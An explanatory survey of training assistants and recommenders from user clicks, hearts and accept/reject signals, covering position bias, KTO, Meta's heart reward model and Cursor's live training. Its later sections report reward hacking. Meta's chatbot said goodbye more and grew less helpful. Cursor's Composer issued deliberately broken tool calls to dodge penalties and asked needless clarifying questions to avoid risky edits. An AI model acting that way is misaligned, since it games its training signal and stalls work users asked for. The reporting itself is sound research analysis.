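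Later systems commonly use two neural networks, or "towers". One turns the item's characteristics into a score $\gamma_d$, and the other turns the slot into a score $\theta_k$. With $\sigma$ again squeezing a number into a probability,

$$P(\text{click on } d \text{ in slot } k) = \sigma(\theta_k + \gamma_d)$$

The developer then discards $\theta_k$ and ranks by $\gamma_d$. This two-tower model differs slightly from the position-based model. If users see slot 2 only 40% of the time, the position-based model caps that slot's click rate at 40%, whereas in the two-tower model a sufficiently attractive item can approach 100% in any slot.

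Zhao, Hong and colleagues at YouTube, in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (2019), added a small tower that takes a video's rank and other inputs related to selection. They chose this over inverse propensity weighting because viewers' behaviour and video popularity can change significantly every day, and the tower learns along with the main model, without random experiments. They tested the correction on logs and live traffic, and report significant improvements for the overall system, which also learned to predict several kinds of feedback.

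Other advertising researchers have looked for ways to use position without a default. *Rethinking Position Bias Modeling with Knowledge Distillation for CTR Prediction* (2022) uses distillation, in which one model learns from another's predictions, and reports gains in live tests on an advertising system. In *Unbiased Ad Click Prediction for Position-aware Advertising Systems* (2020), Yuan, Liu and colleagues warn that some methods for removing the effect of position may introduce another bias.

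The live tests are good evidence that these corrections can raise the clicks and conversions that companies want. The tests don't show that users found the results more relevant, since a system that predicts clicks better can get more clicks for other reasons.

### Better click prediction at Baidu, but not better rankings

The Chinese search engine Baidu released data that let researchers check both outcomes. They include more than 1.2 billion search sessions from April 2022 and about 400,000 search results that experts graded for relevance from 0 to 4. In Baidu's tests, none of four standard corrections clearly beat a model trained on raw clicks.

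Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, suspected a problem with those experiments because a random ordering scored better than every model. They cleaned the data, built new text features, tuned each method carefully and tried again. They found clear position bias, and four ways of estimating it gave similar results.

The table shows how well small ranking models, trained on about 1.8 million sessions, predicted clicks and ranked the results that experts had graded. The ranking score adds up the experts' grades for the top ten results, with more weight on those near the top. The last column gives this score for language models trained from scratch on clicks.

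| Training method | Click prediction error (lower is better) | Ranking score, small models | Ranking score, language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One result at a time, uncorrected | 0.221 | 7.55 | 7.25 |
| Two towers | 0.213 | 7.64 | 7.46 |
| RegressionEM | 0.215 | 7.66 | not tested |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.214 | 7.44 | 6.30 |
| Whole list, uncorrected | not applicable | 7.84 | 8.48 |
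| Whole list, inverse propensity weighting | not applicable | 7.89 | 7.45 |
| Whole list, position and relevance learned in turn | not applicable | 7.89 | 7.80 |

Every correction improved click prediction, but the rankings did not improve consistently. Training on whole lists instead of single results made much more difference than correcting for position. Among the language models, the best had no correction, and inverse propensity weighting lowered the score substantially. BM25, an old word-matching formula that does not learn from clicks, scored 9.54, higher than all of these models. A random order scored 6.69.

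The researchers discuss several explanations. Users may behave in more complicated ways than the position-based model assumes. The models trained on results that Baidu had placed in its top ten, while the experts also graded results from much further down. Baidu's existing ranker may have been too good for clicks to add much. Experts and users may also want different things, in which case a better model of clicks might not agree with the experts. The data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because few of the graded searches also appear in the click log.

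A follow-up, *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models* (de Haan and Hager, 2024), tested one possible cause more directly, that the old ranker had made it harder for the model to separate relevance from position by putting relevant results at the top. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1, a random order scored 0.317, a model trained on raw clicks 0.366, and a two-tower model 0.375, a small but statistically significant improvement. Two methods designed to prevent the suspected problem scored 0.369 and 0.366, no better than the plain two-tower model, and the two-tower model did no worse on searches that the old ranker had handled well. A model trained on a much smaller set of expert grades scored 0.539.

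*Unidentified and Confounded?* later explained more precisely how an old ranker can distort the estimates, but its evidence comes from simulation. In online shopping, *Linear-PAL* similarly reports that complex models can rely too much on an item's rank when position bias is strong. They then predict clicks accurately but rank products worse.

The Baidu results come from one search engine and do not refute the theory behind the corrections, which have worked in many simulations. But when a developer fits a model of how users click, a lower prediction error does not prove that the answers have improved.

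### What carries over to chat

A single answer in a chat has no rank, so the correction applies directly only where an assistant shows several options, such as two answers side by side, suggested replies, or a list of links, products or code completions. Elsewhere, the developer has to identify which features of the interface, in place of rank, affect whether a user sees something or reacts to it.

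| Feature of the interface | Evidence | What a developer can randomise |
|---|---|---|
| Order of a list or of suggested replies | Measured in search, app stores and video | The order |
| Left or right in a comparison of two answers | Inference from the swapped results at the top of a search page | The side |
| Turn at which users tend to click | Written feedback measured by turn in a small set of chats; inference for clicks | When to ask for a verdict |
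| How much of a long answer users read | Inference from how far down a page searchers look | The order of separate parts, or how much appears before a "show more" link |
| How easily users reach each button | Inference from the effects of visibility and screen layout in search | The size, place and order of the buttons |

Position effects are easiest to correct in side-by-side comparisons. Suppose that 20% of users always pick the answer on the left, and the rest prefer the new model's answer 60% of the time. The new model wins 68% of comparisons if its answer is always on the left, and 48% if it is always on the right. Randomising the side gives 58%, which no longer depends on the layout. It slightly understates the 60% preference of users who read both answers, because the users who always pick the left split evenly between the two models.

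The rule about skipped results may work well for a list of suggested replies, because a user who taps the third suggestion has probably seen the first two. Something like the cascade model may also apply when a user regenerates an answer until she gets an acceptable one. She has seen at least part of the earlier answers, so her decision to move on is better evidence about them than a missing click is about a result at the bottom of a page.

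### Turns, long answers and buttons

Turns in a conversation resemble a feed that shows one item at a time more than a page of search results. *Short-Form Video Recommendations with Multimodal Embeddings* (2025) argues that such feeds amplify position bias. In the WildChat conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled, written feedback became more common in later turns. Button clicks may follow a different pattern, perhaps peaking at the end of a conversation, where farewells receive heart reactions.

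Suppose users click on 2% of the replies they like when the conversation ends there, and on 0.5% when it continues. If one kind of reply ends the conversation 80% of the time, users click on 1.7% of the replies of that kind that they like. For a kind that ends it 10% of the time, they click on 0.65%. Even if users like both kinds equally often, the average reward for the first is 2.6 times as high.

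Dividing by the click rate at each turn would not solve this cleanly. In search, the ranker assigns the slot before the user sees the result, but a reply can cause the conversation to end, because it solved the problem or put the user off. Correcting for whether a reply was the last one would therefore remove part of its real effect. The turn number is safer, since it is fixed before the assistant writes. Developers can't shuffle the turns of a conversation, but they can pick a turn at random and ask the user to judge the reply there, before anyone knows whether the conversation will continue.

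Users who don't finish a long answer may approve it without seeing a mistake near the end. Suppose an answer contains a mistake so serious that no one who read it would approve. If the mistake is in the first sentence, which 95% of users read, at most 5% will approve. If it is in the last paragraph, which 40% read, up to 60% may approve. Because each approval applies to the whole answer, training on it could reward answers whose mistakes come late.

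Scrolling and time on screen are rough measures of what users read. Baidu's log contains both, although Hager and colleagues did not use them. Joachims and colleagues cite one study in which reading time indicated interest in news stories and another in which it did not indicate relevance in search, because it varied with the person and the task. A developer could randomise the order of separate items in an answer, such as five restaurant tips, and measure how a bad item's effect on approval changes with its position. This would not work for a proof or a recipe, whose parts have to come in order.

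The effect of button placement is easier to test. Suppose an app shows the thumbs up below each answer but hides the thumbs down in a menu. The developer could swap the two for a random share of users and measure how the number of clicks on each changes. A layout that is the same for everyone affects the ratio of approvals to rejections but does not by itself favour one answer over another. Layouts that vary with the task can distort comparisons between answers. For example, if people on phones ask shorter questions and can reach the thumbs up more easily, short answers will seem more popular than they are. The random survey that measures who responds would also detect this form of response bias.

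A developer could combine these measurements by training a reward model with two towers. One tower would read the prompt and the answer, and the other would receive the turn number, the device and the button layout. Only the first would score new answers. As in search, similar prompts and answers have to occur on different devices and at different turns, or the model cannot separate the effect of the content from the effects of position and presentation. Position also affects some users more than others. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) proposes a correction for this in search, but tests it with simulated users because Baidu's log contains no information about individuals.

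The developer also has to decide what belongs in the second tower. In search, a result's slot is separate from its content, so removing the slot's effect leaves the result's relevance intact, but length and layout are part of an assistant's answer. Users may approve of a short answer because they read all of it, or because they wanted a short one. If the developer treats length only as presentation, the correction removes both effects. Randomising the length setting on similar requests would show how length affects the approval rate, but separating the two reasons would also require evidence of what users read.

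## Updating a language model from yes-or-no feedback

Yes-or-no feedback affects an assistant only once the developer uses it to change how likely the assistant is to give each answer. The simplest method trains the model to imitate the answers that users approved. KTO, published in 2024, also learns from the answers they rejected. Meta trained a reward model on users' heart reactions, then trained its chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Cursor updates its coding models several times a day, directly from what users do with the output.

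### Imitating approved answers

Imitation works like ordinary training on good examples. The developer keeps only the approved answers and trains the model to make them more likely.

Suppose the model from the email example writes the brief reply 60% of the time, the warm one 30% and the long one 10%, and that users approve 50% of the brief replies, 80% of the warm ones and 60% of the long ones. Out of 100 replies, they approve 30 brief, 24 warm and 6 long. A model that imitated those 60 replies perfectly would write the brief reply 50% of the time, the warm one 40% and the long one 10%. After a second round with new feedback at the same approval rates, it would write the warm reply 51% of the time, more often than the brief one.

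Each round multiplies a reply's probability by its approval rate and rescales the results to add up to one. The reply with the highest approval rate eventually becomes the most likely, but one that the model already writes frequently can stay ahead for a while. Only the ratios between approval rates matter, so if users click on one good reply in a thousand, the developer needs more data but the model still shifts toward the replies users prefer.

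Imitation takes little compute and is stable because every target is a text that the model can already write and that someone liked. Its weakness is that the model learns nothing specific from the 40 replies without approval.

In code completion, users often correct a suggestion, which gives the model better code to imitate. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Tencent that learns from the code a programmer finally left in place rather than from accept and reject buttons. The system records the text before and after the cursor when it makes a suggestion. When the programmer moves to another file or changes that surrounding text, the system takes the code that is now between the two parts. A second language model trims this code to the piece the programmer needed at that moment, and a verification step removes unreliable examples. The completion model then learns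 to produce the trimmed code from the original context.

The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, and the results kept improving as the team added data. Training did not target the acceptance rate itself, so the model had less opportunity to game it. But some of the gain could come from length, because the system trims its examples so that a programmer can check them in seconds, and people may accept short suggestions more readily. The method also assumes that whoever leaves code in place takes responsibility for it. That is more plausible for a programmer at work than for a chat user, who rarely rewrites a bad answer.

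### KTO and its reference point

The established method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt, but users of a live assistant rarely produce such pairs. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) wanted a method that learns from both approvals and rejections without needing pairs.

KTO compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a frozen copy of the model from before training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, it computes

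$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

which is positive if training has made the answer more likely. It then gives the answer a value $v$, measured from a reference point $z_0$:

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(r(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if the user approved} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - r(x,y))\big) & \text{if the user rejected} \end{cases}$$

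Training minimizes the average of $\lambda_y - v(x,y)$, where $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ for approved answers and $\lambda_U$ for rejected ones. The value $v(x,y)$ increases as approved answers rise above the reference point and as rejected answers fall below it. The setting $\beta$ controls how quickly the value levels off.

The reference point is the average of $r$ over the answers that the current model would write. This average, called the KL divergence, measures how far the model has moved from its frozen copy. Training might, for example, make the model more cheerful in everything it writes. If this raises both $r$ for an approved email and the average by 5, the email's value stays the same. To lower the loss, the model has to learn what distinguishes approved answers from the rest.

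Calculating the average exactly would be slow because the model would have to write new answers at every step. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead match each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt, average $r$ over these mismatched pairs, and use 0 if the result is negative. This estimate is biased but takes little compute. Removing the reference point lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53.5% to 49.5%.

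KTO takes the idea of a reference point, and the K and T in its name, from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In their prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some expected level and feel losses more strongly. The typical participant in their gambling experiments weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. KTO instead weights approvals and rejections equally by default, and on most benchmarks it worked better with slightly more weight on approvals.

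The two weights also compensate for unequal numbers of approvals and rejections. With $n_D$ approved and $n_U$ rejected answers, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le 1.5$$

If users reject ten answers for each one they approve, each approval should count 10 to 15 times as much as a rejection. This balances the two groups' influence on training but does not correct response bias. In the earlier example with 700 thumbs up and 1,200 thumbs down, the same rule makes each approval count 1.7 to 2.6 times as much as a rejection. Inverse propensity weighting makes it count four times as much, because satisfied users were a quarter as likely to click as dissatisfied users. A developer therefore can't balance the groups and correct response bias with the same pair of weights.

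The rule works even less well for hearts. If silence counts as rejection and one reply in a thousand gets a heart, each heart must count at least 999 times as much as a silence. One accidental tap would then have as much influence as a thousand ordinary replies.

KTO has some protection against accidental taps because the curve $\sigma$ is steepest at the reference point and flattens on both sides. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer whose $r$ is 40 below the reference point gets only 7% of the maximum weight. If training has made an approved answer that much less likely, the approval may have been a mistake, and it has little effect on the model. A correct approval of a difficult answer may also have little effect. This doesn't protect against hearts for cheerful goodbyes, since a model learns to write those easily.

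Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO by splitting pairs of answers into separate approved and rejected examples. KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 40.0% after DPO, 53.5% after KTO, and 50.0% after KTO with only one answer from each pair. Another model, Mistral-7B, won 65% of comparisons with reference answers after KTO and 60% after DPO, each with a margin of error of about four points. KTO also outperformed DPO on Llama-7B when the researchers removed 90% of the approved answers and gave the rest more weight.

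These results make KTO a natural choice for yes-or-no labels, and Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend it for them. But they made their labels by splitting comparisons into preferred and rejected answers, so every answer had a label, and even a generous user could not approve of everything. When Liu and colleagues applied KTO to real reactions in chat logs, some models improved and others got worse. Ethayarajh and colleagues also note that DPO should work better than KTO where preference data has little noise and few contradictions.

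### Meta's reward model for hearts

Imitation and KTO can only use answers that someone has rated, so they have few approvals to learn from when about 0.1% of messages receive a heart. Han and colleagues instead used a reward model to train Meta's chatbot, an approach they call RLUF.

They chose hearts partly because heart users were more likely to return. Users whose rate of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. The analysis accounted for how many prompts people sent and how often they generated images. For someone who receives 20 replies on the first day, ten percentage points is two more hearts, and 8% higher odds would mean a 52% chance of being active in the second week instead of 50%. People who already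 like the product may both tap hearts and return, so the correlation does not show that a model that receives more hearts will retain more users.

The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on one million examples to predict hearts. Each example contained a reply, the request, and up to ten turns of conversation. They upsampled replies with hearts to 10% of the examples, a larger share than in live traffic. On later conversations, the model had an AUROC of 0.85, meaning that it scored a random reply with a heart higher than a random reply without one about 85% of the time.

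The model distinguished friendly replies from unfriendly ones much better than it distinguished true ones from false ones. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users seldom give refusals positive feedback. Filtering out unsafe examples barely helped, so the team left them in and relied on a separate safety reward.

Han and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn to rank two answers to the same prompt from yes-or-no labels on single answers. They took an open dataset of annotators' comparisons, kept one random answer from each pair, and labelled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. A reward model trained on these labels was about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on the pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. Because every label came from a comparison, this experiment, like the KTO tests, leaves out differences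 in how readily users approve.

### What upsampling does to the predictions

Upsampling gives the model more hearts to learn from but makes its predictions too high. In live traffic, there are 999 replies without a heart for each one with a heart. In the training data there are only 9, so each heart carries 999/9 = 111 times as much weight as it should. If the model predicts a chance $p'$ under the training mix, the chance in live traffic is

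$$p = \frac{p'}{p' + 111\,(1 - p')}$$

| Predicted chance of a heart | Chance in live traffic |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 7.5% |
| 99% | 47% |

The formula keeps individual replies in the same order, but it can change the order of averages. Suppose one assistant's replies all have a predicted chance of 50%, while half of another's have 90% and half have 5%. The first has the higher average prediction, 50% against 47.5%, but the second would receive about four times as many hearts in live traffic. Training that maximises the average raw prediction would therefore favour the wrong assistant. A developer can avoid this by converting every prediction with the formula before averaging. A calibration check on data that also contains 10% hearts would not reveal the problem.

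### More hearts, less help

Before training on the reward model, Han and colleagues tested it as an offline predictor. They had ten earlier versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the predicted chance of a heart for each version. The averages correlated at 0.95 with the changes in heart rate that A/B tests had measured for those versions. Han and colleagues suggest using the score to stop a release that would lower the heart rate, alongside separate checks of accuracy, helpfulness and safety. However, nobody had trained those ten versions to raise the score, so the correlation is weak evidence that the score would predict the heart rate of a model trained to raise it.

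The team next trained a 70-billion-parameter model with three rewards. The helpfulness and safety rewards came from reward models trained on annotators' judgements, and had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The heart reward had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. For each prompt, the model generated four replies and the team trained it on the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. This is close to imitation, except that the reply to imitate is chosen by reward score rather than by users.

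Each of the three versions then answered at least a million live prompts.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts in live traffic | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average predicted chance of a heart | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrong refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
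| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The predictor ranked the versions correctly but overestimated both gains, with its average prediction rising by 18% and 33%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where they were already most common. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed.

Han and colleagues write in their introduction that training maintained helpfulness and safety, but they also report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. Those percentages are hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero. The helpfulness model was trained on paired comparisons, so the difference between two scores can be converted into the probability that annotators would prefer one reply to the other. The baseline scores 0.25 higher than the version trained most heavily on hearts, which means annotators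 would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. For the version with a weight of 0.1, the figure is about 52%.

Some of the new behaviour, such as saying "bye" more often, probably gained few hearts and made some conversations worse. Per 100,000 replies, the version with a weight of 0.3 received 28 more hearts and wrote 2,080 more replies containing "bye". In the training data, such replies were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. At that rate, the additional goodbyes would account for only about two of the 28 hearts, and most of the rest probably came from the warmer tone. Some users who typed something unclear got one farewell after another.

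The researchers saw no reward hacking in the version with the lower weight of 0.1, but it still wrote "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline. Both heart-trained versions asked only about half as many follow-up questions. The researchers suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply's helpfulness score is high, but they did not test this.

### A second Meta team and its reasons for caution

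Another team at Meta decided against using such signals as a direct reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes models for the artificial characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team also trained models to predict several signals, including a thumbs up, a heart, and whether the user would write again within ten minutes.

They found four problems. Users often gave a thumbs up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so the thumbs model favoured long answers over questions. Clicks also came at the end of conversations, along with thanks and flattery. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a model could score well by recognising the use and ignoring the quality of the response. The models also relied too heavily on how satisfied the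 user had seemed in earlier turns.

The team therefore used comparisons by trained annotators as the main reward. They used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs up or continue the conversation only to help rank candidate replies, and trained the model to imitate the best ones. A flawed signal does less damage this way because it only affects the ranking of a fixed set of plausible replies, so training can't keep producing new replies that exploit it.

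Reward models based on annotators' judgements can fail too. In the twelfth version, a reward model trained on user traffic scored the new replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, while one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The team now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning. Seven of the eight models the team released after the launch raised engagement, but engagement in character chat may be a poor measure of whether an assistant gives good advice.

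### Cursor Tab and the decision to stay silent

Cursor Tab suggests a code edit while a programmer types, and she can accept it by pressing the Tab key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, and every suggestion it shows gets a verdict, because the programmer either accepts it or doesn't. With so many verdicts, Jain and his co-workers could use the policy gradient, which updates the model directly from live rewards:

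$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

The term $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ is the change in the model's parameters that would make suggestion $y$ more likely. The update multiplies that change by the reward and averages over the suggestions that users saw. If an acceptance earned 1 and everything else 0, a single update would be the same as imitating accepted suggestions. Negative rewards also make rejected suggestions less likely.

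They also let the model learn when to suggest nothing. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The average reward for showing a suggestion is above zero only if $p$ is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted earns 0.15 on average, so the model should show it, while one with a 20% chance earns −0.05, so the model should show nothing. For any other threshold $c$, the developer can set the reward to $1-c$ for an accepted suggestion and $-c$ for a rejected one. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated because it also accounts for a suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code.

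The older solution is a separate filter that decides whether to show each suggestion. Jain cites a 2022 analysis of GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, which found a small model with 11 inputs that hid suggestions scoring below 15%. The policy gradient instead trains the main model to make this decision, and that model already represents the code in far more detail.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, users therefore accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01 times as many) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss. If the old acceptance rate had been 30%, for example, rejected suggestions would have fallen by about 30%. Either the model stopped making suggestions that hardly anyone would have accepted, or its remaining suggestions improved.

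Cursor and Meta each tested their own product. Cursor reports these figures without sample sizes or margins of error, and its public account gives outsiders less to check than that of Han and colleagues, who published what their training made worse.

### Composer and two ways around the reward

Cursor applied the same approach to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. This is harder because a single task involves many actions. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current model, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the weights. It then tests the new version, including on its own CursorBench, and deploys it if nothing important has got worse.

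Cursor prefers real users to simulated ones because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no margins of error for these results either. The faster responses also don't show that the answers were better, because response time doesn't measure user approval.

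Composer learned two ways to exploit its reward. The first involved broken tool calls, which are badly formed commands to read a file or run a program. Cursor had been discarding examples with broken calls as invalid, so Composer learned to issue one when it was likely to fail the task, because the whole attempt then received no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

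The second involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Suppose, for example, that a kept edit scores 1, a rejected edit −1 and a question 0. An edit with a 30% chance of being kept then scores −0.4 on average, which is worse than asking a question. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, even when the request was already clear, and the share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the share.

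Tab gets the same zero for staying silent. That zero is useful because a programmer who is typing hasn't asked Tab for anything and loses little if it shows nothing. But someone who asks Composer to fix a bug does lose something if it avoids the work, so the value of doing nothing has to depend on what the user asked for.

Jackson and colleagues argue that hacks are harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because real users want their work done, and that each hack works like a bug report. This holds when the hack annoys users and the company records their annoyance. In the case of the broken calls, the company discarded the evidence, and at Meta, some users gave the goodbyes hearts.

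### How often to update

Cursor trains Tab on a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours and Composer on a cycle of about five hours. Nie and colleagues released a new model roughly once a month. Much of the reason for short cycles is to keep the data fresh, since importance weights for older answers become unreliable in long texts. Jackson and colleagues add that live rewards are noisy even with fresh data and require large batches. Older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

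Nie and colleagues measured part of this effect by training the same starting model once on prompts from the latest model's conversations and once on prompts from earlier versions. The newer prompts increased the depth of engagement by 10.6% and its breadth by 1.6%. Reward models also went out of date. One trained on annotators' comparisons up to September 2024 matched 72.5% of the comparisons in its latest batch, but only 57.2% of those from October, where chance is 50%. Adding the October data raised the October figure to 72.1%.

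A little reuse of old data can still help. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to keep following its instructions when another model tried to talk it out of them. With one common training method, keeping examples for up to 25 updates improved results, but keeping them for 50 made results collapse. Another method, which also learned from written feedback, did not collapse at 50. The experiment used only 100 scenarios with automatic rewards, so the limits could be quite different for user clicks.

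In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) make the broadest argument for constant updating. They hold that a deployed system should never stop learning if it still receives a trustworthy reward. They give four reasons why a fixed model falls behind: its own actions change its users, the world changes, the developer's goals change, and situations arise that training never covered, such as the release of a new software library that a coding assistant has to use. They answer the objection that fixed models are safer by pointing out that fixed models also get worse with time. They advise developers to monitor a learning system continuously and keep an older version ready to take over.

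Behdin and colleagues' evidence is weaker than their argument. Their account of Cursor Tab repeats the company's figures. Their other commercial example is the ride service Lyft, whose system for matching drivers and riders learns from live results and added more than $30 million a year in revenue. But a completed ride is a much clearer sign of success than a heart. They restrict their claim to trustworthy rewards, yet they count click-through rates as trustworthy even though position and presentation distort them. They also accept that regular retraining can be a form of continual learning, so part of the dispute is about who or what decides when to retrain.

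Updating less often provides more evidence for each update. Suppose an assistant writes a million replies a day and one in a thousand gets a heart. Five hours of traffic yields about 208 hearts, and chance typically changes that number by about 14, or 7%. Over a month, which yields 30,000 hearts, the typical variation is only 0.6%. Tab avoids this problem because it gets feedback on every suggestion.

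A short cycle also favours signals that arrive quickly. A five-hour cycle can include whether a user accepted an edit and whether she complained in her next message, but not whether the edit is still there days later or whether she returns the next day. Composer's users currently respond within about an hour of a suggested edit, soon enough for a five-hour cycle. For an assistant whose advice takes days to prove right or wrong, a short cycle would train the model mostly on users' first impressions.

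People also need time to notice when something goes wrong. Nie and colleagues ran each live test for seven days, and Composer could go through more than 30 updates in that time. A developer who updates that often depends on automatic checks to catch problems such as the falling edit rate, and has to know in advance what to measure. Updates every few hours therefore suit code completion, where verdicts are plentiful and quick, much better than a chatbot that learns from hearts. For the chatbot, a monthly update that also uses an annotator-trained reward is safer.

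## Feedback loops between the model and its own data

Each update changes the model's answers, and users' reactions to those answers become the data for the next update. This feedback loop can go wrong in three ways. Users judge only the answers the model gives, so it may never collect the evidence that would correct it. Its answers may also change what users want or drive some users away, so that later judgments reflect different tastes or different people. And when users mistake a bad answer for a good one, the model trains on its own error and repeats it more often.

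### Answers that never get a second chance

Suppose users would approve each of two answers, A and B, 50% of the time. The system tries each answer five times. By luck, A gets 3 approvals and B gets 2, so their observed rates are 0.6 and 0.4. A system that always shows the answer with the higher observed rate now shows only A. As more verdicts come in, A's rate settles at its true value of 0.5, but this is still above 0.4, so B stays hidden and its estimate stays too low. The system shows B again only if a run of bad luck takes A's rate below 0.4, which happens about one time in three.

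Here the mistake does no harm, because the answers are equally good. But an answer with a 60% approval rate also gets two or fewer approvals out of five about one time in three. If B were such an answer, the log could look the same, and the assistant would lose 0.1 approvals on every later reply, a loss that exploration rules are meant to prevent.

A language model samples its answers, so it doesn't drop B at once, but it can still lose B gradually. Suppose it writes A and B equally often, and in each round the developer retrains it to imitate 100 approved answers. One round's data might by chance contain 55 As and 45 Bs, and the model would then write A 55% of the time in the next round. Nothing pushes the shares back toward 50%, so they drift randomly until one answer disappears, which takes about 140 rounds on average.

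Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated what such a loop does to a community of 100 users. Each user had fixed tastes and picked one item per step, partly by taste and partly by the item's place in a recommended list. For pairs of similar users, they measured overlap as the number of items both had picked divided by the number either had picked. They compared this with the overlap under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true tastes.

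When the recommenders were trained only once, the overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. When they were retrained at every step for 90 steps, it rose above the ideal level and kept rising, without making users any better off. Users who benefited least from the recommendations had generally become most like their nearest neighbour. Because tastes never changed in this simulation, the extra similarity came entirely from retraining on choices that earlier recommendations had influenced.

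Pinterest, where people save images called pins, ran into a similar problem with real users. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) reports that the first model to rank suggested pins made users over 30% more likely to save or click one. Months later, the engineers trained a new model with the same inputs on newer logs, but it did not outperform the one already running. They suspected that the logs now covered only pins that the existing model ranked highly, whereas a new model has to rank every candidate. They therefore answered a small share of requests with randomly chosen pins in random order. Models trained on this smaller dataset outperformed those trained on the ordinary logs. The improvement supports the engineers' explanation, though Pinterest gives no figures for its size.

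*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) suggests how much a recommender can miss. It describes a field experiment on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. For a week in 2022, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform gave a higher ranking to videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. It assigned users to the campaign at random, and the researchers compared 100,000 users in the campaign with 100,000 outside it. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and usage stayed higher for several weeks afterward.

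According to the researchers, the recommender had rarely shown these users celebrity videos, so it had too little data to learn that they liked them. The campaign supplied the data, and the recommender then showed more such videos. Because users were assigned at random, the experiment is strong evidence that the campaign raised usage. The explanation is less certain, because the campaign may also have made people like celebrity videos more. The effect is also surprisingly large, given that only 18% of the campaign group received a reminder, against 2% of the other users, and the extra ranking stopped after one video. If the explanation is right, breaking the loop made the recommender better at finding videos people would watch but also kept more of them up at night.

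The evidence on whether recommenders narrow people's choices is mixed. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) cites a study of the film site MovieLens in which users were offered and watched a narrower range of films over time. It also cites studies of online news that found evidence against this effect, and a study of Facebook in which people's own choices mattered more than the algorithm. In online retail, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) found that as shoppers relied more on recommendations, each bought a wider range of products, but the community as a whole bought a narrower range. It notes that controlled experiments on a real retail platform had found the same pattern.

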